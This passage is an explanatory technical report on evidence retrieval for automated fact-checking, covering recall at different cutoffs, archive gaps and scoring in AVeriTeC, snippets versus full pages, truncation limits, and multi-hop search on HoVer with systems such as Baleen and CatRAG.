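Each cell below gives recall at 5, 10 and 20 results, in per cent.

| Retriever | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck | AVeriTeC |
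|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 22, 49, 81 | 14, 23, 34 | 8, 13, 21 | 13, 13, 13 |
| BM25 | 21, 46, 75 | 10, 18, 28 | 6, 12, 18 | 12, 12, 12 |
| SANCTUARY | 65, 68, 68 | 19, 26, 30 | 12, 18, 26 | 8, 12, 17 |
| AIC CTU | 73, 74, 75 | 24, 30, 35 | 10, 12, 12 | 7, 8, 8 |
| *Documents searched* | *5,183* | *5,240* | *394,269* | *32,818* |

TF-IDF's results on SciFact show how a cutoff can make a checker miss low-ranked evidence. With the same queries and ranking, a checker that keeps the top five abstracts loses 78% of the reference evidence, while one that keeps the top 20 loses 19%. About 59% of the evidence therefore ranked between 6 and 20.

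AIC CTU has almost the opposite pattern. Its top five results contain nearly all the SciFact evidence it finds, and the next 15 add less than two percentage points of recall. It is much better than TF-IDF for a judge that reads five abstracts, but slightly worse for one that reads 20. A developer who compared the two by recall at 5 but then passed 20 results to the judge would therefore have chosen the slightly worse retriever.

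A higher cutoff is less of a remedy on the climate datasets. Even with 20 results, no retriever exceeds 35% recall on ClimateFEVER or 26% on ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck's collection is about 76 times the size of SciFact's, which must make the search harder. But size can't explain the low recall on ClimateFEVER, whose collection is about as small as SciFact's.

TF-IDF also beats BM25 on every dataset. Usmanova and colleagues think this is probably because BM25 penalises length, which they say puts long Wikipedia passages and scientific abstracts at a disadvantage. But the penalty depends on a document's length relative to others in the collection, so the explanation works only if the reference documents are longer than the rest, and the researchers don't report whether they are. TF-IDF adjusts for length too, because cosine similarity divides by the magnitude of each document's vector of word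 weights.

### Why the AVeriTeC figures are hard to interpret

On AVeriTeC, the order is reversed for the top five results. TF-IDF finds 13% of the evidence, while the two systems that did best on SciFact find only 7% and 8%. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that word overlap works better for evidence from the open web than dense retrieval trained on encyclopaedic claims.

Neither part of that is convincing. Claims share about as many words with their evidence in AVeriTeC as in SciFact. Both struggling systems had also competed in the AVeriTeC shared task, whose claims come from fact-checking sites, not an encyclopaedia.

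The difference may have more to do with the measurement. On the other three datasets, a result counts if annotators marked that document as evidence. AVeriTeC's reference evidence consists of written questions and answers, so a result counts if its wording is similar enough to one of them. A page that contains the answer in quite different words might therefore count as a miss. In the table, SANCTUARY leads AIC CTU by 17% to 8% at 20 results. But when the same study scores how closely the two competition systems' questions and answers match the reference ones, AIC CTU leads by 0.33 to 0.22.

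In the AVeriTeC column, TF-IDF and BM25 each have the same recall at 5, 10 and 20 results. The researchers attribute this to the median claim having only one reference document, so further results can't raise recall once that document appears in the top five.

Raising the cutoff doesn't change recall for a claim whose only reference document is already in the top five. But TF-IDF's recall at 5 is only 13%, so many claims have reference documents ranked lower. If a claim's only reference document ranks seventh, its recall is 0 at 5 and 1 at 10, which raises the average. The average would stay the same from 5 to 20 only if no claim in the test had additional reference evidence between ranks 6 and 20. On SciFact, TF-IDF ranked most of the evidence in that range.

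The random method also has the same recall, 0.54%, at all three cutoffs, although 20 random documents should include about four times as much reference evidence as five. SANCTUARY's recall more than doubles over the same range, so there was more evidence to find. I think the most likely explanation is a scoring error, perhaps one that counted the same few results at every cutoff, but nothing in the study confirms this.

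 The word-matching figures at 10 and 20 are best ignored, and so is SANCTUARY's apparent lead there.

Recall at K also depends on what counts as one result. For HerO 2, Yoon and colleagues compared retrieving single sentences, short chunks and whole documents on AVeriTeC's development claims. With ten results, whole documents covered 52% of the reference facts, three-sentence chunks 41% and single sentences 37%. Ten documents naturally contain more of the evidence than ten sentences, but the judge would also have to read far more text, about 42,000 tokens at the 2025 average of about 4,200 per page.

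### Small stores and full collections

Low recall can result from evidence ranking too low or being missing from the collection. Pavlíček and colleagues designed an experiment that distinguishes these two causes. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims written to be difficult for checkers. Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, judged all 293 claims. They ran the checker once with very small collections and once with full ones, with a limit of 40 candidates and eight passages both times.

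The small collections contain only material that annotators had marked as evidence. The FEVER collection has 46 passages, the FEVER 2.0 collection has 52, and each AVeriTeC claim has its own collection of one to ten questions with answers. Almost any search succeeds when it can return 40 candidates from collections this small. A single hybrid search gave the judge complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had reference evidence. The small collections are therefore a control condition, useful for studying the errors that remain when the search has found the evidence.

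The full collection for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 is a copy of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each. For AVeriTeC, the checker searched about 73,000 archived web pages across the 100 claims. The table shows how many claims had complete reference evidence at each stage of a single search.

| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC (cited pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with reference evidence | 66 | 62 | 99 |
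| Complete in the collection | 66 | 62 | 39 |
| Hybrid search, candidate pool | 54 | 57 | 9 |
| Hybrid search, evidence packet | 54 | 55 | 6 |
| Word matching | 43 | 43 | 7 |

The word-matching count for AVeriTeC refers to the packet. The researchers don't specify the stage for the two Wikipedia counts.

On the Wikipedia claims, hybrid search left the evidence for 17 of 128 claims out of the pool, which held the top 40 of 20.8 million passages. The evidence for two more claims reached the pool but not the packet. A larger packet could therefore have recovered the evidence for at most two claims, while a larger pool might have recovered more.

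Hybrid search did much better than word matching, but merging the results may explain little of the improvement. Dense retrieval alone, with the same reranker, recovered complete evidence for 54 FEVER claims and 57 FEVER 2.0 claims.

These recovery rates, 82% and 89% at the packet, may also be too high. Pavlíček and colleagues had used the 293 claims while developing their system, and many of the FEVER claims are variants of one another. They later ran the same search on 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims. Complete evidence reached the packet for 75% of the FEVER claims that had any, and for about 60% of the FEVER 2.0 claims. The larger set is probably the better guide, especially for FEVER 2.0, where it has far more unrelated claims.

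### Missing pages in the AVeriTeC archive

The largest loss in the AVeriTeC column comes before any ranking, because many of the cited pages are missing from the archive, even though the organisers deliberately added the annotators' pages when they built it. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a likely cause in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. One competing team found that the text extraction software had failed on at least one reference document for 297 of the 500 development claims (59%). This is close to the 61% of claims with a missing page in the later experiment, but the two groups of claims are different, so the match is only suggestive. The 2025 collections also had missing text, with only 593 of an average 1,019 addresses per claim providing usable text.

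Ranking was also a serious problem. The archive held every cited page for 39 claims, but the hybrid search brought all of those pages into the pool for only nine of the claims and into the packet for only six. The number of passages can't be the whole reason, because each AVeriTeC claim had roughly 550,000 to search, compared with Wikipedia's 20.8 million.

How the organisers built the archive probably made ranking harder. They collected pages by searching Google for the claim, for the annotators' questions and answers, and for decoy versions with altered names, dates or events. Most passages in such a collection are likely to be closely related to the claim, whereas most of Wikipedia is irrelevant to any one FEVER claim.

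Russo and colleagues found a similar gap between easy and hard collections. Their hybrid retriever placed a chunk of the right article in the top ten for every neutral claim when it searched Full Fact's own articles, split into short chunks. The figure was 68% when it searched only the articles' sources. A published fact-check repeats the claim and gathers the evidence in one place, while the sources may never mention the claim.

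This also casts some doubt on the 2024 competition. For some claims in the second half of the dataset, the archive accidentally included human-written fact-checks of those claims. The organisers later released a version without them.

### When a checker misses the page but finds the evidence

A checker that misses the reference page may find a different fact that settles the claim. In *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) give the example of a claim that Dr Fauci issued a press statement advising against outdoor masks. One page might show that somebody else made the statement, and another might show that it said something different. Either would refute the claim, but an annotator may have recorded only one. Useful pages can also appear after the annotators have finished.

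Human ratings from the 2024 competition suggest that systems often find relevant evidence that doesn't cover the reference evidence. Thirteen teams rated samples of evidence, mostly from competing systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 278 system samples the organisers kept as usable, about 36% got one of the two lowest ratings for covering the reference evidence, but only 11% did for relevance to the claim. Relevant evidence isn't necessarily enough to judge a claim, so these figures don't show how many apparent misses were harmless.

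The count of six AVeriTeC packets could be too low, because other pages may have contained the same evidence, or too high, because any passage from a cited page counts. To find out, people would have to read the packets and decide whether each is enough for a verdict.

### How the AVeriTeC competitions score evidence

The competitions score evidence by its content, not by the page it came from. In 2024, the organisers used METEOR, a measure of how closely the words of two texts match. For each claim, an algorithm pairs the system's first ten questions and answers with the reference ones in whatever way gives the highest total:

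evidence score = (highest total METEOR score of the pairs) / (number of reference pairs)

A system needed an evidence score of at least 0.25 for its verdict to count. Suppose it returns one question-answer pair, and this matches one of the reference pairs with a METEOR score of 0.6. The evidence score is 0.30 if there are two reference pairs, so the system passes, but 0.20 if there are three, so it fails. A system can therefore pass without finding everything the annotators found.

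The score had almost no correlation with human ratings for coverage, at 0.005 on one standard measure and −0.024 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one case, a system's evidence contradicted the reference evidence by giving different numbers but still scored highly because the wording was similar. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two copies of every question to their baseline's output, its evidence score rose by two points.

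For 2025, the organisers switched to Ev2R recall. A language model splits the reference evidence into separate facts and checks whether the retrieved evidence supports each one:

Ev2R recall = (reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports) / (all reference facts)

This should deal with differences in wording, since "went automatic" can support a fact about automation. It also catches contradictory numbers that METEOR would miss. Extra evidence doesn't lower the score, although only the first ten questions count.

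But it doesn't solve the problem of alternative evidence. For the claim about drinking in South Africa, Akhtar and colleagues accept that the country's rank and the average amount per person may both be valid evidence. If the reference evidence has only the rank, a system that finds only the average has a recall of zero, because the average supports none of the reference facts.

The original version of Ev2R partly addresses this by averaging two scores, one for agreement with the reference evidence and one for how strongly a separate model favours the correct verdict when given the retrieved evidence. A system with good alternative evidence can then get up to half the marks. The competition left out the second score, so its scoring can still count a useful page as a miss.

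The winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but the 2025 systems had to check newer claims, use smaller models and finish each claim within a minute. The drop therefore doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse at finding evidence.

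## Snippets, truncated text and pages left unopened

Even when a search ranks the right page first, the judge may never read the sentence that matters. In the Tarn Head example, the search engine's snippet may leave out the harbour trust's ninth paragraph. A checker that downloads the page may keep only the first few thousand characters. Or the judge may get the page in its search results and answer without opening it.

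A log of search results would look the same in all three cases, with the harbour trust's page at the top. But downloading full pages fixes only the snippet problem. If the page is cut too short, the system needs a longer limit or a better way to choose passages. A model that doesn't open pages needs different instructions or training, or has to receive the text automatically.

### Why many checkers read only snippets

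A page's snippet depends on the query. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, a help page for website owners, Google creates snippets automatically, mostly from the page's own text, and tries to show the part most relevant to the search. A search for "tarn head lighthouse automated" might show the decisive sentence, while a search for the claim itself might show one about the keeper's cottage. A badly worded query can find the right page but return a snippet that leaves out the evidence. Google sometimes uses a summary written by the site's owner, and owners can shorten or block their snippets.

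The VeriScore checker (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024, *VERISCORE*) works entirely from search-result extracts. It uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge the title, link and snippet of up to ten results.

Reading snippets instead of full pages greatly reduces the amount of text. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me More Details*, collected search results for 10,000 English claims. The average snippet had 37 words and the average page 544. Min and colleagues found an average of 35 facts per biography. With one search per fact and ten results per search, a checker would read about 13,000 words of snippets or 190,000 words of full pages. To read the full pages, it would also have to download 350 of them, and many downloads fail. For another dataset, Hu and colleagues could automatically extract text from only 71% of the pages.

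Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019), in *MultiFC*, saved the full pages for almost 35,000 claims but gave their model only the snippets. They wanted to avoid long documents, tables, PDFs and videos, and they expected a snippet to summarise the part of the page most related to the claim. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) also takes its evidence from the top ten search results, without reranking. The checker in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) instead extracts the full text of the highest-ranked credible page for each query, because snippets often lack context.

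Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims using VeriScore's search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unidentified systematic review, and the search may have missed the right pages for others. Some claims also need more background than a snippet gives. In a later sample, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, because no result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era.

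VeriScore puts undecided claims in the same "unsupported" category as contradicted ones, even if the evidence is just further down the page.

### What people could tell from snippets and full pages

Hu and colleagues measured how much snippets leave out. They took 100 claims from XFact, a multilingual collection from fact-checking sites, and had students examine the snippets and the full pages. One group saw the correct verdict and decided whether the evidence was sufficient to reach it. This group found the snippets sufficient for 46% of claims and the pages for 82%. A second group had to work out the verdicts themselves and were right 40% of the time with snippets and 71% with pages.

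The second result is more convincing, because evidence can easily seem sufficient to someone who already knows the answer. It is also worse for snippets than it looks, because "false" is the right label for about 42% of XFact's test claims, even though the students had seven labels to choose from. If the sample was similar, answering "false" every time would have been about as accurate as the students were with snippets.

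One example is a claim about mRNA vaccines that circulated on Arabic social media. The snippet leaves out the page's information about deaths after vaccination, so someone who read only the snippet would judge the claim true. According to the full page, neither the vaccine trials nor the countries that had been vaccinating for more than three months had reported any deaths, so the correct verdict is false. A snippet like this is more harmful than an irrelevant one because whoever judges the claim has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

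These figures are now mainly of historical interest. XFact dates from 2021, and search engines may choose their extracts differently today.

Full pages also contain a lot of irrelevant text. The students found that 78% of the pages were not directly related to the claim, while 37% of the snippets contained irrelevant information. Each claim had about five pages, so only about one per claim was directly related. Hu and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text made the students' verdicts less accurate. But whether the students used snippets or pages, the share of correct verdicts was about 87% of the share of claims with sufficient evidence, so there is little sign that the extra text confused them.

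The researchers' own system, built on an early language model called BERT, had an F1 score of 40.9 with snippets and 46.0 with sentences selected from full pages. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses a label or gives it wrongly.) The irrelevant text did make some difference, since the score fell to 45.0 without a limit on the number of sentences, but this was still well above the result with snippets. Adding the six sentences around each snippet gave only 41.7, probably because the useful sentences were often elsewhere on the page.

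An earlier experiment seemed to show that snippets are good enough. In *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources*, Karadzhov, Nakov and colleagues (2017) trained a system on true and false claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Its best version classified 78.3% of the test claims correctly with snippets and 80.0% with pages, a difference of two claims out of 120. A simpler version did slightly better with snippets than with pages. The researchers concluded that there was no need to download the pages.

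But their system split each page into groups of three consecutive sentences and used only the group most similar to the claim, which is much like making a snippet. Either method would probably leave out the harbour trust's sentence. The experiment compared one short extract with another, so it doesn't really conflict with the later result.

### Length limits

A checker that downloads full pages may still have to truncate them. Suppose each paragraph of the harbour trust's page has 600 characters. The ninth paragraph then starts after 4,800 characters, so the checker will see it if it keeps the first 6,000 characters of the page but not if it keeps only the first 4,000.

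Fact-checking systems differ widely in how much text they give a model to read. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, trained judges that read at most 512 tokens, with 64 for the claim and the rest for up to eight pieces of evidence. Each piece can have up to 96 tokens, so only four full-length pieces fit. Usmanova and colleagues cut documents at 4,096 tokens for one of their judges, slightly less than the average page in the 2025 AVeriTeC collections. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave models up to 40,000 characters of a page at a time.

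A tight limit on evidence length can also reduce the benefit of better ranking. Chen and Li gave two small language models either 256 or 2,048 tokens of evidence from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables. A claim counted only if the verdict was right and the evidence complete. The researchers then replaced BM25's choice of evidence with a reranker's, without changing the verdicts. The gain was 3.8 points larger at 2,048 tokens than at 256 for one model and 3.1 points larger for the other. The effects on FEVER and SciFact didn't meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

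Software can warn a checker when it cuts a text, but the missing part may not matter. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests a flag that appears whenever a model receives only part of its input. Only a third of the flagged inputs had lost the decisive text. That proportion depends on where the test placed the decisive text, but discarding every flagged page would be wasteful. The paper recommends rereading the page with a larger limit or a different method.

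A checker can pick passages from the whole page instead of keeping only the start, but this also loses evidence. Hu and colleagues had annotators mark the useful sentences for 100 claims. Three standard selection methods found only 8% to 11% of these sentences when they picked five, and 43% to 53% when they picked fifteen. Only 9% to 12% of the fifteen picked were sentences the annotators had marked.

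### Pages that the model never opens

Adaptive checkers often have one tool for searching and another for opening pages. *OpenFC* (2026) instructs its model to visit a page only if the page is likely to contribute material evidence. The model has to judge that largely from the snippet, so snippets can be valuable even when the checker reads full text. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), removing 25-token snippets from a list of page sections lowered a search system's accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points.

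The model may wrongly treat the snippet as the answer. Walters and colleagues tested this with 225 facts that changed after the models' training, including sports transfers, company revenues and drug labels. A model that relies on memory or an old page is likely to give the earlier value, which the researchers call a stale answer.

One prompt gives the date as 8 August 2026 and asks whether Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, searched PayPal's own website, received 18 results and opened none of them. It confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

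That example comes from a live test in which Luna used OpenAI's web search. Luna searched in all 1,747 episodes (single attempts to answer a prompt) but opened no page in 53.6% of them. Ordinary use may produce more errors, because most prompts in the test required a fixed answer format. In a separate check without search, that format reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points.

The researchers also ran a frozen test on 223 of the facts, in which Luna and six configurations of open models received the same ten saved results for each fact, whatever they searched for. If the results lacked the page with the correct answer, the researchers added it. The accuracy figures below cover only direct questions and exclude cases where the model declined to answer.

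| Model | Episodes with no page opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 85.8% |

Luna left pages unopened far less often here than in the live test, so this behavior seems to depend on the search tools as well as the model. Accuracy varied much less than how often models opened pages. Gemma without reasoning opened no page in almost two-thirds of episodes but was about as accurate as Luna.

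One reason is that the snippets often contained the answer. The next table shows how often at least one snippet in the saved results had the current value, and how often at least one had the old value.

| Type of fact | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of well-known people | 91% | 53% |
| Company revenue and listings | 90% | 44% |
| Sports transfers | 72% | 70% |
| Company officers | 69% | 62% |
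| Chemical classifications | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

For drug labels, a model almost always had to open a page to find the new text. For transfers, the snippets gave the new club for 34 of the 47 players and the old club for 33, so they gave both for at least 20 players. For those players, a model that reads only the snippets has to guess which club is current.

Across all seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were stale (87 of 1,366). The rate was 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened, and 1.7% when it opened a page without citing it. A cited page contradicted 6.4% of snippet-only answers, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited an opened page.

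### Would opening the page have helped?

These rates don't show that opening a page would have prevented the stale answers, because the models chose when to open one. A weaker model may skip more pages and also make more mistakes for other reasons. Qwen3-8b, the smallest model, opened pages least often and had the lowest accuracy. A model with high confidence in an old answer may also be less likely to open a page.

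The gap also depends on the type of fact. On sports questions, the open models gave stale answers in 53 of 262 snippet-only episodes, but in 1 of 48 episodes where they cited an opened page. Excluding sports questions narrows the overall gap considerably, with the stale-answer rate falling from 6.4% to about 3.1% for snippet-only episodes and from 1.3% to about 1.2% for episodes citing an opened page.

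Walters and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. Three models checked each claim twice, once with the list of search results in the prompt and once with the athlete's current Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the models accepted the outdated claims.

| Model | With search results | With the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
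| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, so this is good evidence that reading the page would have prevented them. But the prompt with the page also left out the other search results, some of which had outdated snippets, and that may have helped too. A player's Wikipedia page usually gives the new club in its first line, so the benefit might be smaller for a long drug label.

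All the claims were false, so a model could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Qwen3-8b accepted only 1 of 50 claims when it had no evidence, but made eight errors when it had the page. Those eight are misjudgements, since the evidence had reached it. In a related test, the researchers examined the models' internal scores and found that, even in failures, the page usually raised the new club's score but didn't lower the old club's score enough.

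*PaperAsk* (2025) reports a similar gap for claims about scientific papers. Chatbots failed on 12% to 18% of the checks when they had to fetch the papers through their web interfaces, but on 1% to 3% when they received the full text. They tended to read the abstract first and read further only if it seemed insufficient. The web versions also searched for additional sources, so unread text may not explain the whole difference.

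Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether models read the right page once a search has found it. They gave two models difficult research questions and put a page containing the answer first in the search results, with a 500-character preview. The models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of episodes. When they put the decisive passage in the prompt instead, accuracy was 35 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 18 points higher for Nemotron. Each model had only about 25 questions, and the Nemotron figure is very uncertain.

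Qwen3.5 also did 51 points better with the decisive passage than with a neutral one, and Nemotron did 22 points better, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers had picked out the passage beforehand, so the models didn't have to find it within a page. The result therefore combines the benefit of opening the page with that of finding the right part.

In another test with 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of answer pages in the results rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the models opened those pages no more often. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

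## Claims that need several pieces of evidence

A checker can read the right page and still miss evidence if the claim also depends on another page. Some of these claims join independent facts. For example, "Tarn Head lighthouse is 20 metres tall and has had no keeper since 1987" needs evidence about both the height and the keeper. The claim contains the words to search for each, so a checker can split it and run the two searches in either order.

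A multi-hop claim is harder to check because the checker has to find one fact before it knows what to search for next. In HoVer, Jiang and colleagues use the term more loosely, counting one hop for each supporting article. A claim that compares two people therefore has two hops, even though a checker could look both of them up at once.

### The founder of Acme

The Acme claim from Pavlíček and colleagues, "The founder of Acme was born in France", is multi-hop in the strict sense.

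| Passage | Content words shared with the claim | What the checker must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | "Acme", and "founded" if the search treats it like "founder" | Only the claim |
| Mira was born in Alder | "born" | The founder is Mira |
| Alder is a city in France | "France" | Mira was born in Alder |

The passage about Alder is probably the hardest to find. France appears in so many encyclopaedia passages that BM25 gives the word little weight. A dense retriever has a similar problem, because nothing in the claim distinguishes Alder from Lyon or Lille. The query "Which country is Alder in?" would find the passage easily, but the checker can't write it until it knows where Mira was born.

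If the claim is false, the passage that completes the refutation may not even contain the word "France". For example, if Alder is in Belgium, that passage is "Alder is a city in Belgium", which shares no content words with the claim.

The number of hops also depends on the collection. A newspaper profile that calls Mira "the French-born founder of Acme" would support the claim on its own, and a checker that found it could stop after one search.

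### How losses compound

If a checker finds each passage with probability r, and finding one passage makes it neither more nor less likely to find the others, the chance that it finds all n is:

P(all n found) = rⁿ

If a checker has a 90% chance of finding each passage, independently of the others, it finds both passages for 81% of claims that need two, all three for 73% of claims that need three, and all four for 66% of claims that need four. To find all four for 90% of claims, it would need a 97.4% chance of finding each one.

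Real misses are rarely independent. If a search misses each of four passages for 10% of claims, it could find all four for anywhere from 60% to 90% of claims. The figure is 90% if all the misses fall on the same claims, which might happen if those claims are badly worded or about obscure people, and drops to 60% if every miss falls on a different claim. Misses may spread out like this when passages compete for a few places in the results, since a query that favours pages about Acme will tend to push pages about Alder down.

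In a chain, 90% is usually the chance of finding a passage once the checker has found the earlier ones. The checker still finds all four passages for 66% of claims, but it finds later passages less often than earlier ones. If every failure ends the chain, average recall is 77% instead of 90%.

### How HoVer hides the names

More than 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia article, so Jiang and colleagues built HoVer to test claims that need two to four. They started from HotpotQA, whose questions each need two articles, and had crowdworkers turn the questions and answers into claims. Other workers then replaced a name in some claims with a description taken from a third article, and sometimes repeated this with a fourth.

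One original claim is that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for 2006, in a NASCAR series. The three-hop version replaces his name with "the Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", where CART is another racing series. A four-hop version also replaces the Ford Fusion with the model that Trevor Bayne drives. Each replacement means that one more article has to be found, without a name that would have helped the search.

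Jiang and colleagues ran one TF-IDF search of Wikipedia for each claim. For claims that the evidence supports, the table shows how often the top results included every article the claim needed.

| Results kept | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

The added chance of a miss with each extra article explains only part of the drop. With 100 results, the two-hop figure matches a search that finds each article about 89% of the time. At that rate, the search would find all four articles for 64% of the four-hop claims, but it did so for only 15.6%. Either the articles behind longer claims are harder to find, or the misses are spread over more claims. The first explanation is likely, given that the names were removed.

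Claims in HoVer probably omit the names a search needs more often than real claims do, since people rarely refer to a car as the model that Trevor Bayne drives. The dataset also provides little evidence about finding refutations. Annotators had trouble telling "refuted" from "not enough information" on these claims, and in a check of 100 labels another annotator agreed with only 63, so Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels.

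One of their examples is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence that he worked with an English director that year contradicts part of the claim but doesn't refute it, because he could have made another film with an American director. With a multi-step claim like this, finding every passage that links the actor to one film and its director may still leave the claim undecided.

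### Baleen: search, condense, search again

A natural response is to search in stages and let each result shape the next query. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021), in *Baleen*, did this with small models that they trained for the task. Their example is a HoVer claim that the MVP (most valuable player) of a game Red Flaherty umpired was later elected to the Baseball Hall of Fame. Baleen handles it as follows:

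1. It searches with the claim and retrieves 25 passages, including one about Flaherty.
2. A model scores every sentence in those passages. A further model reads the best sentences together and keeps the useful ones, here the statement that Flaherty umpired in the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
3. It adds that sentence to the claim and searches again. This finds the page on the 1965 World Series, from which it keeps the fact that Sandy Koufax was MVP.
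4. It adds that sentence too. The next search finds Koufax's page, which records his election to the Hall of Fame.

Baleen isn't given the number of hops in a claim. In the HoVer tests, it always searched four times, skipping passages it had already retrieved, and retrieved 100 passages in total.

Condensed queries are short, but they still contain words that mislead the search. When the right page is the one on the 1965 World Series, the words "Baseball Hall of Fame" in the query bring up other pages. Baleen's retriever therefore scores each passage only on the parts of the query that match it best.

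The table shows the share of supported claims for which each system found every reference passage within 100 results.

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, one search | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| ColBERT-Hop, repeated searches | 95.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Baleen, repeated searches | 97.7% | 93.1% | 85.1% |

Repeated searching can't explain all of the very large gap between TF-IDF and Baleen on four-hop claims. ColBERT-Hop, Khattab and colleagues' comparison system, also searches repeatedly, but it finds all the evidence for fewer than half of these claims. Baleen and ColBERT-Hop also use much better retrievers than TF-IDF.

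When Khattab and colleagues replaced parts of Baleen, condensing mattered less than its place in the design suggests. A version that carried forward the top-ranked passage instead of selected sentences still scored 80.0% on four-hop claims. Replacing Baleen's retriever with an ordinary ColBERT retriever lowered the score to 73.4%. The score fell most, to 65.6%, when they changed how Baleen learned the order of the hops. Annotators mark which passages a claim needs but not which to look for first, so Baleen's training uses the retriever's own rankings to decide which passages are easiest to find next. The replacement used a simpler rule, based on whether one page mentions another's title.

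The best evidence for searching again comes from stopping Baleen early. It selected exactly the right sentences for 4.3% of four-hop claims after one search, 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. Most of the gain comes with the second search, probably because one search can find several needed passages at once. But each search adds 25 passages, so some of the improvement may come from reading more text. A fairer comparison would let the single search return 100 passages.

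### HoVer results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems have barely improved on Baleen's five-year-old figures. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report F1 scores for evidence retrieval of 82.3, 83.1 and 81.1 on two-, three- and four-hop claims, compared with 81.2, 82.5 and 80.0 for Baleen. F1 gives credit for partly correct evidence, so these scores don't show how often either system found all the evidence for a claim.

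Zheng and colleagues argue that later searches can drift off course when a system appends earlier evidence to the claim. Their system instead links the words of the claim and the evidence in a graph and derives the next query from that graph. When they replaced this method with appending, verdict accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Verdict accuracy measures what a search found only indirectly, but such a small drop is weak evidence that drift is a major problem on HoVer.

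In *Breaking the Static Graph*, Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured average recall and complete recovery on 1,000 HoVer claims with three or four hops. They kept only the top five passages, so a four-hop claim had room for just one unneeded passage. The last two columns of the table show what complete recovery would be if every passage were equally easy to find and misses were independent.

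| Retriever | Average recall | Complete recovery | Expected, three passages | Expected, four passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.8% | 8.2% | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| Embedding search | 65.7% | 22.1% | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.2% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| CatRAG | 76.8% | 42.5% | 45.3% | 34.8% |

Every observed rate falls between the two estimates, so the simple formula is a decent guide here. This doesn't prove that misses are independent, because two opposing effects may roughly cancel. Some passages are surely harder to find than others, which lowers the rate of complete recovery, while misses that cluster on the same claims raise it.

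These systems differ more in how often they find all the evidence for a claim than in average recall. CatRAG's average recall is 11 points higher than that of embedding search, but it finds complete evidence for almost twice as many claims. It still misses some of the evidence for more than half of the claims, even though the collection has only 9,440 passages, gathered around the test claims. A search of all Wikipedia would probably do worse.

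HippoRAG 2 and CatRAG are designed to follow a chain within a single search. They turn the collection into a graph that connects people, places and other entities with each other and with the passages that mention them. A simulated random walk starts from entries related to the claim, and the passages it reaches most often rank highest. The walk tends to get stuck around entries with many connections, such as "Nobel Prize". CatRAG, which Lau and colleagues developed, uses a language model to rate the connections so that the walk favours those relevant to the claim. It also starts the walk partly from the names in the claim.

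Lau and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding the heavily connected entries, but the change they measured is small. On 100 questions from another dataset, the weight on the most connected 1% of entries fell from 45.7% to 42.5%. Starting from the names may matter more on HoVer, where removing this step lowered recall by 3.2 points, while removing the model's ratings lowered it by 1.8.

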